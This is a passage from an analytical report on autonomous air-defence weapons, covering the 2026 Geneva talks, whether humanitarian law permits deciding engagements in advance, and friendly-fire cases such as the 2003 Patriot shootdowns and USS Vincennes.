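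Other governments also wanted to soften some of the same wording. On 2 September, according to the United Nations transcript, Britain suggested dropping "traceable" and keeping "explainable". Singapore and Australia wanted to qualify the standard of predictability with a word like "adequately". None of the three asked to remove the whole subject, but their requests show that the United States and Russia were not alone in finding the draft too demanding.

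Human Rights Watch judges in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) that the report understates the progress made but is still a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty.

### Two more years

The treaty's Review Conference, which met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026, had to decide whether to negotiate. Austria, Brazil, Mexico, New Zealand and South Africa had asked for a mandate to negotiate, and Austria had warned that another round of discussion would settle nothing. Russia wanted the group to remain "a forum for discussions". The United States wanted a mandate of several years, with more sessions and with subgroups for legal and technical questions. Halfway through the week, Stop Killer Robots published *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*.

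The conference gave the group of experts two more years to develop an instrument. It did not open negotiations on a new protocol, and it left the group to recommend whether the instrument should be legally binding, according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026). Ziegler (2026) also describes the outcome as a minimal consensus, in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*. The group is to meet in March and again in August and September 2027. If it keeps its consensus rule, one government can prevent it from recommending a binding treaty.

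Until then, no new rule requires the owner of a missile-defence gun to change anything. The group could still write an exception for urgent attacks, although governments that already read the text as permitting control in advance have little reason to ask for one. Turkey has already recorded its view that the clause in the late draft allowed autonomous functions for self-protection, as long as they stay within parameters that a person authorised beforehand. The group is more likely to return to the mission parameters, because France wants more expert work on them and they raise a difficult question for fast defences. If a raid turns out larger or faster than the crew expected, a system that widened its own limits might save the ship, but it would also be acting outside the only human decision that applied to the attack.

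Singapore, which had raised the example of air defence, told the preparatory meeting that a binding treaty would hardly be effective without the states that build and use these weapons. It was open to more detailed work on legal, operational and technical issues. The United States proposed that governments voluntarily exchange information on how they apply the law to such weapons. If those exchanges covered how long crews take to judge a track and when they switch to automatic mode, they would provide evidence largely missing from the public debate over speed.

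## Does the law of war allow the decision to be made in advance?

The law of war very probably allows the decision to be made in advance for a gun that shoots down missiles far out at sea, because the crew can foresee nearly everything the gun might hit and the legal answer would be the same in almost every case. This reasoning weakens as more can change between the decision and the shot, and against some targets it fails however fast the attack is.

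Written out in full, the speed argument has five premises:

1. An attack is coming.
2. No person can respond in time.
3. The machine can.
4. The response is lawful.
5. A person's earlier decision to switch the machine on is enough.

If all five are true, the machine may select and engage the target by itself.

### An attack is coming

A crew usually switches its gun to automatic before any missile is in the air. The United States' *Implementing International Humanitarian Law in the Use of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2019), a working paper for the Geneva talks, describes a commander who activates a defensive system because of a general risk of rocket or missile attack, without knowing of a particular one. The commander has only a forecast, and the system later uses a radar track to determine whether something is attacking, which it may get wrong. Deciding in advance therefore assumes that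 whatever triggers the gun will very likely be an attack. This assumption is safe on the open sea in wartime, but not under an air route.

Governments can also appeal to the right of self-defence. Kleczkowska (2023), in *Autonomous Weapons and the Right to Self-Defence*, argues that an armed attack has begun once the other side launches a missile, even if it has not landed. A weapon that intercepts the missile is reacting to an attack already under way, and she considers such weapons indisputably legal. She opposes using autonomous weapons to strike before any attack, because the law on anticipatory self-defence is vague and the weapons are unpredictable.

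Her argument settles whether the state may use force at all. Humanitarian law still governs each shot, and as Kleczkowska notes, the International Court of Justice has held that proportionate self-defence must also comply with it. Under Additional Protocol I of 1977, the main treaty on the conduct of hostilities, violence against an enemy counts as an attack even if its purpose is defensive, so a ship that fires at an incoming missile is carrying out an attack.

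### Too fast for a person, but not for the machine

Whether a person can respond in time depends partly on which weapon the person has. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) holds that using an autonomous weapon cannot itself excuse a failure to take precautions that another weapon would have allowed. It gives the example of a weapon that works so fast that its user cannot intervene to prevent civilian harm. Speed is therefore a valid reason for acting without a human decision only if the attack is too fast for a person to respond to with any means reasonably available to the defender, not just because the defender's own weapon is too fast for a person to follow.

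A ship that detects a slow missile at the horizon and carries longer-range interceptors may have over a minute for a person to decide whether to fire. If a ferry is nearby, the duty to take precautions may require the crew to use that time. The crew has little legal reason to do so when there are no civilians for miles, because these precautions exist to spare civilians.

An autonomous weapon's ability to do its job depends on more than good aim. iPRAW, the International Panel on the Regulation of Autonomous Weapons, asked governments in Geneva for examples of autonomy making target selection more precise, and not only the weapon's effect. The ICRC says autonomous weapons are inherently less reliable in war than in peacetime, because an enemy tries to hack, deceive or obstruct them. Good results on a test range are therefore only partial evidence that a weapon can do its job.

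### What the person who switches it on has to judge

A person who activates an autonomous weapon does not choose the specific object it will hit or when. The ICRC concludes that this person must assess every strike the weapon might make throughout the area and time in which it operates, and allow for reasonably foreseeable changes. This standard is demanding, and the practical way to meet it is to reduce the number of things that could happen.

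The rule of distinction requires that everything that could set off the weapon be a military objective when the weapon strikes it. According to the ICRC, activating a weapon against troop carriers is an indiscriminate attack if civilian vehicles in the area could reasonably be expected to trigger it. So is activating a weapon without knowing what else might trigger it. A captain therefore has to consider what else might fly fast towards the ship, because the gun checks an object's speed and course, not whether it is a missile.

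To judge proportionality in advance, the captain can imagine the worst strike that is reasonably foreseeable, since the harm and advantage of a strike that has not happened cannot be weighed. If even that strike would be acceptable, so would the others. Far out at sea, the worst case may be shells falling into empty water, against the advantage of saving a ship and its crew, but beside a town it may be debris falling on a market.

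The ICRC and the United States assess proportionality differently. The United States asks whether the risk to civilians from activating the weapon is excessive compared with the military advantage expected from activating it. Suppose a commander expects a gun to stop forty rockets in a month, and one of those interceptions is likely to drop debris on a crowded street. The forty interceptions together might easily pass the US test. The ICRC would weigh the harm expected from that one interception against the advantage of that interception alone, unless the strikes are so closely related that they form a single attack. Nobody knows beforehand which interception it will be, which is a fair objection to the ICRC's approach, but the commander knows where the street is and can often set the gun not to fire over it.

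The duty to take precautions covers whatever is "feasible", meaning practically possible in the circumstances at the time, including humanitarian and military considerations. For a defensive system, the United States mentions warning civilian air traffic, monitoring the weapon while it operates, and using rounds that destroy themselves if they miss. The ICRC accepts that technical features help but says they do not fulfil the duty by themselves. It says instructions issued before an attack are also insufficient on their own, because the duty to call off an unlawful attack continues.

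After switching the gun on, the crew must still do what it feasibly can until the gun fires, such as watching the radar picture and switching the gun off when an airliner approaches, so the decision to switch it on is not enough by itself. Once a missile is eight seconds away, there may be nothing more the crew can do, and the earlier decision has to be enough for those seconds.

### How long the assessment lasts

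Humanitarian law sets no limit in hours on how far in advance the decision can be made. In *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a joint SIPRI and ICRC report, Boulanin, Davison and colleagues (2020) say that a user may sometimes reasonably assume that everything matching the weapon's target profile, such as incoming missiles or naval vessels, is a military objective and will remain one throughout the operation. The assumption would not hold for a bridge unless someone controls the surroundings in real time, because a bridge is a military objective only in certain circumstances. They conclude that human supervision seems necessary in all but the most static and predictable settings.

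The facts behind an assessment go out of date at different rates. A missile will still be a missile later, but a radar picture goes out of date quickly. An airliner flying at 250 metres per second covers 100 km in under seven minutes, so an empty screen is little evidence that the sky will be empty ten minutes later. A closed airspace stays empty as long as pilots know about the closure and obey it. A captain who relies on a closure can therefore reasonably leave the gun on for longer than one who relies on a glance at the screen.

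The length of the operation also matters. Suppose unexpected aircraft come within range of the gun at random, on average once in 100 hours. The chance of at least one in *t* hours is then 1 − e^(−t/100), which is about 6 per cent over six hours, 81 per cent over a week, and practically certain over six weeks. Most of these aircraft would not be flying fast towards the ship, so the gun would not fire at them. Still, a captain planning a six-week operation has to assume that an unexpected aircraft will come within range, though this is unlikely in a six-hour one.

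Article 36, a British campaign group named after the treaty rule on reviewing new weapons, argued in a 2016 paper that letting a weapon operate over a larger area or for longer always reduces control if the surroundings are equally complex. It acknowledged that a large stretch of sea may still be easier to understand than a small area on land.

The case for deciding in advance therefore rests mainly on two points. Incoming munitions keep their military status, and limits on area and duration stop the assessment from becoming too old. But the machine may mistake something else for a munition, and the limits restrict how much can go wrong without showing anyone what has changed. iPRAW calls such limits "boxed autonomy" and notes that they may contain a weapon's problematic effects without making the weapon itself more predictable. Both objections are sound and are reasons to choose the place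 carefully and keep watching it, but they do not show that an advance decision is unlawful where nothing else is likely to trigger the gun.

### Human Rights Watch's objection about timing

Human Rights Watch accepts that human control need not be absolute, but says it should be exercised at the time of attack and "not long before". Its main example is proportionality, which it wants the user to judge for each specific attack. A captain who makes that judgement at breakfast cannot base it on the circumstances of an attack at noon.

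One reply depends on when an attack begins. The ICRC and Boulanin and colleagues both hold that it begins when a person activates the weapon. From then on, anything in the area that fits the target profile is in direct danger, much as it would be from a newly laid mine. If so, the captain at breakfast makes the judgement at the time of attack. Other lawyers think an attack begins only when the weapon detects or selects a target. The judgement might then have to be made in the last eight seconds, when nobody could make it. The United States says that merely activating a weapon might not be an attack.

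This reply does not answer the objection, because even if the attack is treated as starting in the morning, the captain still does not know then who will be flying at noon.

A better reply starts from the proportionality rule, which forbids attacks that may be *expected* to cause excessive harm. The test is what a reasonable commander could foresee when deciding. All weapons leave some gap between the decision and the effect, if only the time a shell spends in the air, so a gap cannot be unlawful in itself. The gap matters only if something relevant is likely to change during that time. For a missile on the open sea, a judgement made in the last eight seconds would nearly always agree with one made hours earlier, so the crew loses little by deciding early. Human Rights Watch is right about towns, where a bus or a group of children could appear and reverse the judgement within a minute.

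Both sides can cite landmines as a precedent. The United States points out that soldiers may lawfully lay anti-tank mines without having a specific tank in mind. The ICRC points out that states first tried to make mines safer by fencing them, monitoring them and limiting how long they stay active, but in 1997 most states decided this was not enough for mines triggered by people and banned those. Landmines are therefore a much better precedent for advance decisions about attacking tanks than about attacking people.

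Governments could also stretch the word "attack" until one judgement covers a whole campaign. Article 36 argues that people must make a legal judgement about each attack, and that a machine may not go from one attack to the next without a new judgement. An attack can include several shots, so firing at eight missiles that arrive within a minute could reasonably count as one attack, but firing at one missile at noon and another at four o'clock could not. The crew has four hours between those two missiles to look again at the area and the settings, so requiring a new judgement after each raid would add little to its work.

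Jensen (2020), in *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict*, argues that Article 57 of the Protocol, which contains the rules on precautions, requires an analysis but doesn't require a human to carry it out, as most of this debate assumes it does. He adds that machines may one day do the analysis as well as people or better. On his view, a sufficiently capable weapon could assess proportionality afresh at the moment of firing. That would solve the problem of assessing it in advance, but it wouldn't satisfy Human Rights Watch, which wants a person to make the judgement.

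Article 57 does address "those who plan or decide upon an attack", which most naturally means people. *So Man Created Robot in His Own Image*, a law article on autonomous weapons, takes the more common position that the law requires a reasonable human assessment at some point in the decision cycle, and that the open question is when. The disagreement hardly matters for the guns now in service. These guns measure speed and course and so cannot carry out the analysis Jensen describes, which means their crews have to do it beforehand on either view.

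### Shooting down a mortar round and shooting back

iPRAW asked the Geneva delegates to imagine two systems that both select and engage targets without human intervention. One intercepts incoming munitions. The other does the same but also fires back at the place they came from.

The mortar round described earlier spends 35 seconds in the air, which leaves the interceptor perhaps 20 seconds to destroy it. The radar track also shows roughly where the round came from. Suppose the other system can return fire just as quickly.

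Returning fire cannot save anyone from a mortar round already in flight. It can only destroy the mortar or stop the next round. That may still be urgent, because a mortar crew can fire again within seconds or drive off within minutes. But the deadline depends on what the crew does next, and the defenders can take shelter or intercept further rounds in the meantime. An officer may have time to look at a drone picture or check whether the launch point is in a school yard.

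The machine has little information about the source of the fire beyond its location. The mortar is a military objective, but the people around it may not be. A shell fired back might take half a minute to arrive, and by then the mortar could be gone while the people nearby are still there. In iPRAW's view, the system's design and continued supervision could provide meaningful human control over the interceptor, but the counterattack needs an understanding of the situation at the source and a legal judgement before any use of force.

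| Premise | Shooting down the round | Firing back at its source |
|---|---|---|
| An attack is coming | Yes, if the radar track is right | Yes, on the same evidence |
| No person can respond in time | Often true | Often false, because return fire cannot stop this round anyway |
| The machine can | It can recognise the round | It can locate the source but may not know who is there |
| The response is lawful | Usually | Depends on who and what is nearby |
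| The earlier decision is enough | Yes, with limits and continued checks | Only if people already have good reason to think no civilians are near the source |

The United States also treats the two tasks differently. Its paper describes an active protection system as a weapon that engages targets the commander did not know about when activating it. It describes counter-battery radar, which finds the source of incoming fire, as a source of information for a person deciding what to strike. The paper does not say that the law forbids automating the second task.

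If the incoming fire comes from a lone warship on an empty ocean, people might be able to judge a counterattack in advance almost as easily as an interception. The legal difference between the two therefore depends on what people know about the target and its surroundings, whether or not the return fire is called "defensive".

### What urgency changes

Distinction and proportionality have no exception for urgency. Even when time is short, a captain who knows that an object is an airliner may not attack it, and a commander may not accept excessive civilian harm. Urgency mainly affects which precautions are required, because a check that takes a minute is not feasible in eight seconds.

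Urgency can affect how much evidence a person needs to reasonably believe that a target is a military objective, though the duty to attack only military objectives stays the same. For machine assessments that help a person decide, the United States considers how reliably the machine avoids mistaking civilian objects for military ones, what other information the operator has, and how urgent the decision is. If the machine is rarely wrong, intelligence supports its assessment and combat is under way, relying on it seems reasonable. If the machine often raises false alarms, the context contradicts its assessment and nothing is urgent, the operator should look for more information first.

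The preparations are rarely urgent, though. A navy may have years to test the gun and days to study flight routes before a voyage. A crew that knows it will have no time to check a target at the end has more reason to do this work beforehand. A commander who had time for it but skipped it cannot use the lack of time in the last eight seconds as an excuse.

### Who answers for a wrong engagement

A state is responsible for what its armed forces do, including when a weapon fires by itself. Holding an individual criminally responsible is harder. Amoroso and Tamburrini describe an "accountability gap" in *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?*. A war crime requires a guilty state of mind, such as intent, knowledge or recklessness, and the commander, the programmer and the manufacturer can each argue that they played only a limited part and that the weapon was unpredictable.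 GIGA (2026), a German research institute, also describes accountability as spread among these groups.

Suppose the ship's gun shoots down an airliner. If the captain knew that an air route crossed the area and left the gun on automatic anyway, a court could well find the captain reckless. If the captain had made every reasonable check and a hidden software fault caused the shot, there may be no crime, and perhaps no breach of humanitarian law by the captain. Investigators would then turn to the people who tested and approved the gun. Officials who had known about the fault and told nobody would bear the most blame.

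In all of these cases, the sailor at the screen bears little responsibility for the last few seconds, when there was nothing useful to do. Because the gun acts so quickly, responsibility shifts to the people who earlier chose its settings, switched it on or approved it for service. Article 36 expects an investigation to start with the decision to activate the weapon, even if the fault turns out to lie elsewhere.

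Jensen recounts an older version of this problem. When governments negotiated the Protocol in the 1970s, Switzerland complained that the phrase about those who "plan or decide" might burden junior officers with their superiors' duties. According to the official commentary, a large majority of delegations wanted one provision to cover every situation, including close combat in which junior officers make serious decisions. The United States says that a command carries out these duties as a whole and that not every individual performs each one. That is realistic, but everyone can then easily assume that someone else has checked the flight routes. Standing orders could name the officer who makes the assessment and state when the assessment expires.

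The United States also suggests that weapons record their own operation, which would help investigators. Kleczkowska points out that fully controllable weapons also malfunction and cause unavoidable civilian harm, so the accountability gap is not unique to autonomous weapons. But the gap is probably wider with autonomous weapons, because often nobody made a decision about the particular object the weapon hit.

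### Machines that target people

*Increasing Complexity* (2023), a publication by the Dutch peace organisation PAX, observes that air defence guns such as Phalanx have raised far fewer legal and ethical concerns, partly because the missiles they shoot at have nobody aboard. The ethical objection is strongest against weapons that select people.

One concern is that a weapon that behaves unpredictably may kill the wrong people. Another is how the decision to kill is made. On this view, a person should make that decision, be able to give reasons for it, and be free to show mercy even when the law does not demand it. Boulanin and colleagues quote Christof Heyns, a former UN expert on unlawful killings, who told the Geneva talks that letting machines determine when to use force against humans reduces people to objects. Applied strictly, this principle would require a person to reason about every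 use of force and would rule out nearly all autonomous weapons. But Boulanin and colleagues suggest a possible exception for purely military targets with nobody inside, such as missiles, rockets and drones. With that exception, even the strict view can allow most missile defence, though a gun that also fires at crewed aircraft is a harder case.

Deciding in advance is also legally difficult because a soldier who surrenders or is too badly wounded to fight becomes protected from attack, and this can happen within seconds. The ICRC notes that there is no single agreed way to surrender. Some states treat a white flag as surrender, while others treat it as a wish to negotiate. To a sensor, a soldier putting down a rifle may look much like one getting ready to fire it. The ICRC and Human Rights Watch both want a treaty to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people.

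Self-defence does not answer either objection. Guards may shoot attackers who run towards a base at night, and few people dispute that. But an automatic gun would still have to distinguish the attackers from villagers fleeing the fight, and recognise anyone trying to surrender. People who make the argument from dignity also accept that guards may kill attackers, but they object to a killing that no person decided on.

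A frightened guard firing at shapes in the dark does not deliberate much, so a supporter of the gun could fairly object to idealising human decisions. But the guard can stop on seeing raised hands, while the gun stops only if it recognises them or a supervisor has time to intervene. The guard also has longer than a gunner facing a missile. Someone running at five metres per second takes 40 seconds to cross 200 metres of open ground, whereas the slower anti-ship missile covers its last two kilometres in under seven seconds.

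Amoroso and Tamburrini propose that people choose the targets by default, with exceptions allowed only by international agreement. One exception might cover weapons that defend places or vehicles with people in them, provided a supervisor can veto the targets they select. Their examples are Phalanx, Iron Dome and Germany's MANTIS, which can all stop incoming projectiles. But they define the exception by what the weapon protects, so read literally, it could also cover a gun that fires at people running towards a base. An agreement on these lines would also need to limit what the weapons may target.

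## Does a person with seconds to intervene control the weapon?

A person with only seconds to intervene usually does not control the individual shot, but may control the weapon well enough over a whole watch. The difference matters because some rules, including the American exemption for local defence, rely on a supervisor who can stop the weapon. In several of the accidents described here, people had the authority to prevent or stop a wrong shot but did not use it.

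### What it takes to stop a wrong shot

Suppose the ship's gun is on automatic and targets a friendly jet flying fast towards the ship. To save the jet, the supervising sailor has to notice that the gun has a target, identify the target, doubt the machine enough to overrule it, and stop the gun before it fires.

Doubt is often the hardest step, because the screen mostly shows the results of the machine's analysis. A sailor whose only information is a symbol marked as a missile has no basis for disagreeing. The evidence that could justify a veto usually comes from elsewhere, and the sailor needs it before the last eight seconds begin.

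The veto works only if:

time before the weapon fires ≥ time to notice + understand + doubt + act

But a sailor with that much time could usually have been asked to approve the shot instead, since approving a shot requires much the same evidence as vetoing it. The speed argument applies when there is less time than that. A shorter warning therefore strengthens the case for automatic fire but makes the veto less effective, so a government cannot fully rely on both in the same engagement.

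A person with only seconds to intervene can sometimes still exercise some control. In a saturation attack, an officer who could never approve 36 separate shots might still block the one aimed at an aircraft already known to be friendly, or halt all firing with a single order. An order that comes too late for one aircraft can still save the next. Shells from Phalanx can't be stopped once fired, but some weapons can be stopped after launch. According to Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, a Patriot operator can abort a missile in flight.

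Supervisors must also stay alert when nothing is happening. Laboratory experiments since the 1940s have found that people watching a display for rare signals start missing more of them within about half an hour. After Patriot shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003, the American general in charge of air defence training described the operators' job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley, an army psychologist with more than 35 years' experience with such systems, thinks it is unrealistic to expect people to supervise reliably under those conditions.

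### Patriot in 2003

Late on 22 March 2003, an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado descending towards its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the official inquiry, explains that Patriot had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The computer's criteria for identifying these missiles were very broad because they covered types from all over the world, although the known threat from Iraq was much narrower.

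The Patriot crew had about one minute to decide. They sent the coded "friend or foe" challenge and got no reply, probably because the Tornado's equipment had lost power without warning the pilots. A simpler code that all coalition aircraft used might have identified the Tornado, but the battery had not loaded it. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the Patriot crew also lacked the wider picture of the airspace. They fired, and the inquiry concluded that if they had waited, Patriot would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

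The Ministry of Defence lists "autonomous" operation among the causes, by which it means that the battery was working largely cut off from its headquarters. In its account, the crew launched the missile. But Bode and Watts say that the United States used Patriot in automatic mode during the war, so it is not entirely clear how much the crew decided. In either case, a minute was not enough to prevent the shootdown. The US Army had trained its crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and the lieutenant who made the decision was 22 and had just finished training. American investigators found no negligence and nobody faced discipline, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

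Commanders then tried to give people another chance to check a target before Patriot fired. They left the system in automatic mode but put its launchers on standby, so that it could not fire until someone returned them to ready. On 2 April, radar interference produced a false track that looked like a ballistic missile. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to ready, intending only to prepare. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. There was no ballistic missile to hit, so the interceptor's seeker found a US Navy F/A-18 nearby and destroyed it, killing the pilot.

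This account, from Hawley, is the clearest example of an automatic mode contributing to a wrong shot. The director had the power to prevent the launch but did not know, or forgot under pressure, that the order would cause it. An Army board later recommended a reprimand for failing to abort the missile after launch. Hawley considers the recommendation unfair and a product of hindsight, because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do.

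The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, reports that Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, with eight successes and one probable success. None of the nine caused any damage or deaths. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties over the same 30 days, and Patriot shot down two friendly aircraft, only one for every 20,500 sorties. But those two aircraft made up 2 of its 11 engagements, or 18 per cent, a rate that the U.S. Army Research Laboratory called unacceptable.

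Both figures are correct. Real missiles were so rare that even a few false alarms made up a large share of all alarms. If 900 missiles had arrived and Patriot had made the same two mistakes, only about 0.2 per cent of its engagements would have been wrong. How much a crew should trust an alarm therefore depends on both how accurate the machine is and how many real attacks the crew can expect. The Defense Science Board similarly said that Patriot's largely automatic procedures suited heavy missile attacks but were a poor match for this war, and it recommended giving operators more control.

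After the second accident, the Air Force required Patriot units to get its approval for each shot, even in self-defence. This made another mistake less likely, but Hawley says that ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for anyone to obtain approval, so the rule effectively kept Patriot from being used. The restriction was still in place in 2017. The Army also added checks to the chain of command and taught crews to question the computer's classifications, using cases like those of 2003. In later tests of new software, however, operators still had similar incidents, particularly when events did not follow the script.

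### When people made the decision

People can make the same kind of mistake without an automatic mode. On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. The captain decided to fire at 10.51, about four minutes after the airliner appeared on the ship's radar. The ship was also fighting Iranian gunboats at the time.

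According to Bode and Watts, in those four minutes the crew mistook the airliner for an F-14 fighter and told the captain it was descending when it was climbing. The display was part of the problem, because the Aegis system had automatically given the airliner a new track number and reassigned the old one to a US Navy jet that was landing on a carrier. Anyone who asked about the old number could have got the details of an aircraft that really was descending. The crew also took the airliner's silence after radio warnings as a sign of hostility, although its pilots were probably not listening to those channels.

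A nearby frigate, the *Sides*, had the same radar data but no Aegis. Its captain held fire because the aircraft was not behaving like a combat aircraft, and its specialists recognised the civilian transponder code at almost the moment the *Vincennes* fired. The crew of the *Sides* therefore reached the right decision in the same four minutes that the *Vincennes* had. However, the *Sides* was not in the gunboat battle, so the comparison is imperfect.

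Fourteen months earlier, the frigate USS *Stark* had waited too long. Its crew watched an Iraqi Mirage for an hour, and the captain chose not to engage it. The aircraft then fired two Exocet missiles, which killed 37 sailors and wounded 21. The ship's defences did not fire at the missiles. The United States afterwards gave its captains in the Gulf more freedom to shoot, which was part of the background to the decision on the *Vincennes*.

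The two cases support an automatic defence that fires only at missiles. Such a gun might have protected the *Stark* even though its captain had decided, on the information available, to spare a crewed aircraft. A captain who trusted the gun could also wait longer before shooting at an aircraft that might be an airliner. But the gun would have to tell missiles from aircraft, and Phalanx's threat test does not do so reliably.

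In January 2020, an Iranian crew operating a Tor-M1, a short-range missile system, had about ten seconds to interpret what appeared on its radar. Its commanders had put the force on the highest alert and warned that cruise missiles were coming. The operator tried to ask for permission to fire but could not get through, and shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752, killing 176 people. Bode and Watts think the crew was probably using manual mode, because an airliner's flight does not fit the profile of a cruise missile.

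They are less sure about Malaysia Airlines Flight 17, which a Russian-made Buk missile destroyed over eastern Ukraine in 2014 with 298 people on board. The missile's launcher seems to have operated without the separate radar and command vehicles that normally support it. In both cases, the people at the controls had little information about civilian traffic, and they might not have learned much more by looking at the same screen for longer.

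### The record since 2024

The best recent example of a close-in gun saving a ship is from the Red Sea. On 30 January 2024, the destroyer USS *Gravely* shot down an anti-ship cruise missile fired by Houthi forces in Yemen, with no injuries or damage, according to CENTCOM (2024), the US command for the Middle East. *A Houthi missile got within a nautical mile of USS Gravely* (Navy Times, 2024) reports that the ship used its Phalanx gun. At 300 metres per second, a missile covers a nautical mile in about six seconds.

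*A Houthi missile was just seconds from hitting a US warship* (Lendon) reports that this was Phalanx's first use in that conflict. The official who spoke to Navy Times declined to explain why the crew had not destroyed the missile farther out with other weapons. The incident shows that an inner defence is valuable when the outer ones fail, but it is weaker evidence that the crew had too little time overall. None of the three accounts specifies whether Phalanx was firing on automatic.

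In December of that year, the cruiser USS *Gettysburg* fired two missiles at American jets returning to their carrier. The first destroyed an F/A-18, whose two crew members ejected and survived, and the second passed one or two plane-lengths behind another. The ship also targeted a third jet but did not fire. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), which draws on the Navy's investigation, reports that the data link between ships and aircraft had been down for about three hours that evening, and that the "friend or foe" equipment had been failing for weeks. The ship's watch team believed that all friendly aircraft had already landed.

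The carrier group heard a voice on the radio say "Stop shooting at us", but the officer on watch did not order a ceasefire for almost five minutes. Both missiles had left the ship within about a minute, so that order would have come too late for the first two jets, though it might have mattered for the third.

Neither Air Force Times nor the Navy's summary attributes the shots to an automatic mode. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) blames too little joint training, poor group cohesion and a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser, meaning people who speak up when a colleague is making a mistake. The case is therefore evidence of how slowly a command can recognise and stop an error, whatever caused it.

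Two incidents in 2026 have even less to do with automatic weapons. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) reports that Kuwaiti air defences mistakenly shot down three American F-15Es on 1 March and that all six crew members survived. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* reports that at least one Kuwaiti fighter was believed to be responsible, in which case a pilot probably made the decision. On 4 December, another American aircraft shot down an American F-16 near the Strait of Hormuz. *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East* (Toropin, 2026) reports that the pilot ejected and was in good condition.

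None of these reports clearly identifies an accident caused by an automatic air defence mode. That is only mildly reassuring, because armed forces seldom disclose which mode a weapon was in. The public record also omits most cases in which an operator stopped a wrong shot, since these leave no wreckage and usually lead to no published inquiry. Accidents alone therefore cannot show how often supervision works.

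### Trusting the machine too readily

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's answer without looking for evidence against it. Noel Sharkey's *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems* describes an experiment by the engineer Mary Cummings, published in 2006, in which people supervised Tomahawk cruise missiles in flight through a computer interface. Operators who only had to approve the computer's recommendation were significantly less accurate when it was wrong.

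This supports the worry that operators will approve whatever the machine proposes. But Sharkey gives neither the number of participants nor the size of the effect. Managing missiles already in flight is also a different task from recognising an airliner in ten seconds, and Sharkey does not say that Cummings varied the time available. Sharkey's case against hurried decisions relies instead on a general distinction in psychology between fast, automatic thinking and slow deliberation. When people think fast, he writes, they suppress doubt, invent intentions, favour what they already believe and ignore missing evidence.

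The accidents fit this description fairly well. On the *Vincennes*, the crew read an intention into a pilot's silence. On the *Gettysburg*, people assumed that the identification equipment was working, so they gave too little thought to what it might miss. However, accidents have many causes, so they do not show the effect of time pressure alone, as an experiment could.

Sharkey, who chairs a group of academics campaigning for robot arms control, sets out five levels of human control:

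| Level | What the person does | Sharkey's view |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Thinks about the target before starting any attack | Ideal |
| 2 | Chooses from a list of targets that the program provides | Acceptable if the person has time and attention to deliberate |
| 3 | Approves a target that the program has selected | Unacceptable |
| 4 | Has a limited time to veto the program's target | Unacceptable |
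| 5 | Takes no part in selecting the target or starting the attack | Unacceptable |

Sharkey objects to the short veto at level 4 for two reasons. First, a person with little time will tend to accept the machine's choice. Second, the weapon attacks if the person does nothing, whereas a level 3 weapon would wait. Confusion, distraction or a broken radio therefore leads to an attack, which in his view undermines the presumptions in humanitarian law that protect civilians.

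The second objection is stronger because better training does not remove it. His example is less convincing, because he attributes the Patriot accidents to the demand for a fast veto, but the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado seems to have launched the missile itself, which is closer to level 3. The F/A-18 was shot down after a director gave an order without realising it would fire the weapon.

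Sharkey's levels also don't depend on what the target is. A ship's gun on automatic is nominally at level 4 but effectively at level 5 in the last two seconds, so it is unacceptable under his scheme even when the target is a missile over an empty sea. More deliberation would hardly ever change the decision to fire at that missile. Sharkey gives good reasons for not counting a two-second veto as human control, but they don't show that the gun is unacceptable, because the crew may have controlled it adequately by choosing where and when to switch it on.

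### Has thin control become normal?

Bode and Watts argue that air defence has already made it normal for a person to have only a few seconds to supervise a weapon. Over several decades, armed forces gradually handed tasks to machines, and operators who had once controlled the weapon came to supervise it. Bode and Watts believe this practice has set an unspoken standard for how much human control is appropriate, while diplomats in Geneva debate what the standard should be.

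Since 1987, American law has required an "affirmative human decision" before a ballistic missile defence system uses lethal force, but according to Bode and Watts nobody has defined the phrase. Hawley says the similar requirement of "positive human control" has had little effect on how the Army designs or uses these weapons, and that officials consider it met even if there is little more than "a warm body" at the controls.

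Bode and Watts would require that operators understand how the weapon chooses targets and where it tends to fail, know what is happening around it, and be able to question its choices and abort, for control to be meaningful. These conditions are sensible, and a crew can learn how the weapon works and fails before an attack. But nobody can do much questioning in two seconds, so a strict reading would rule out many of the guns that ships now carry.

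They give good evidence that people had little control in particular engagements. Their wider claim, that states have come to regard this level of control as appropriate, is harder to establish. Their catalogue of 28 systems mainly records what the machines can do, not how crews use them, and their detailed cases are all failures. In at least one of those cases, that of the *Vincennes*, people identified the target and decided to fire.

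The Air Force's takeover of Patriot's firing authority also counts against the claim, because a government tightened human control after an accident despite some military disadvantage. Bode and Watts reply that such tactical changes did not lead anyone to reconsider the spread of automation as a whole. That seems right, and it is consistent with the American forecast in Geneva that autonomy will suit more and more situations. Still, governments may have accepted weak human control over firing at missiles without accepting it for other targets.

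### Better training, better screens and the cost of waiting

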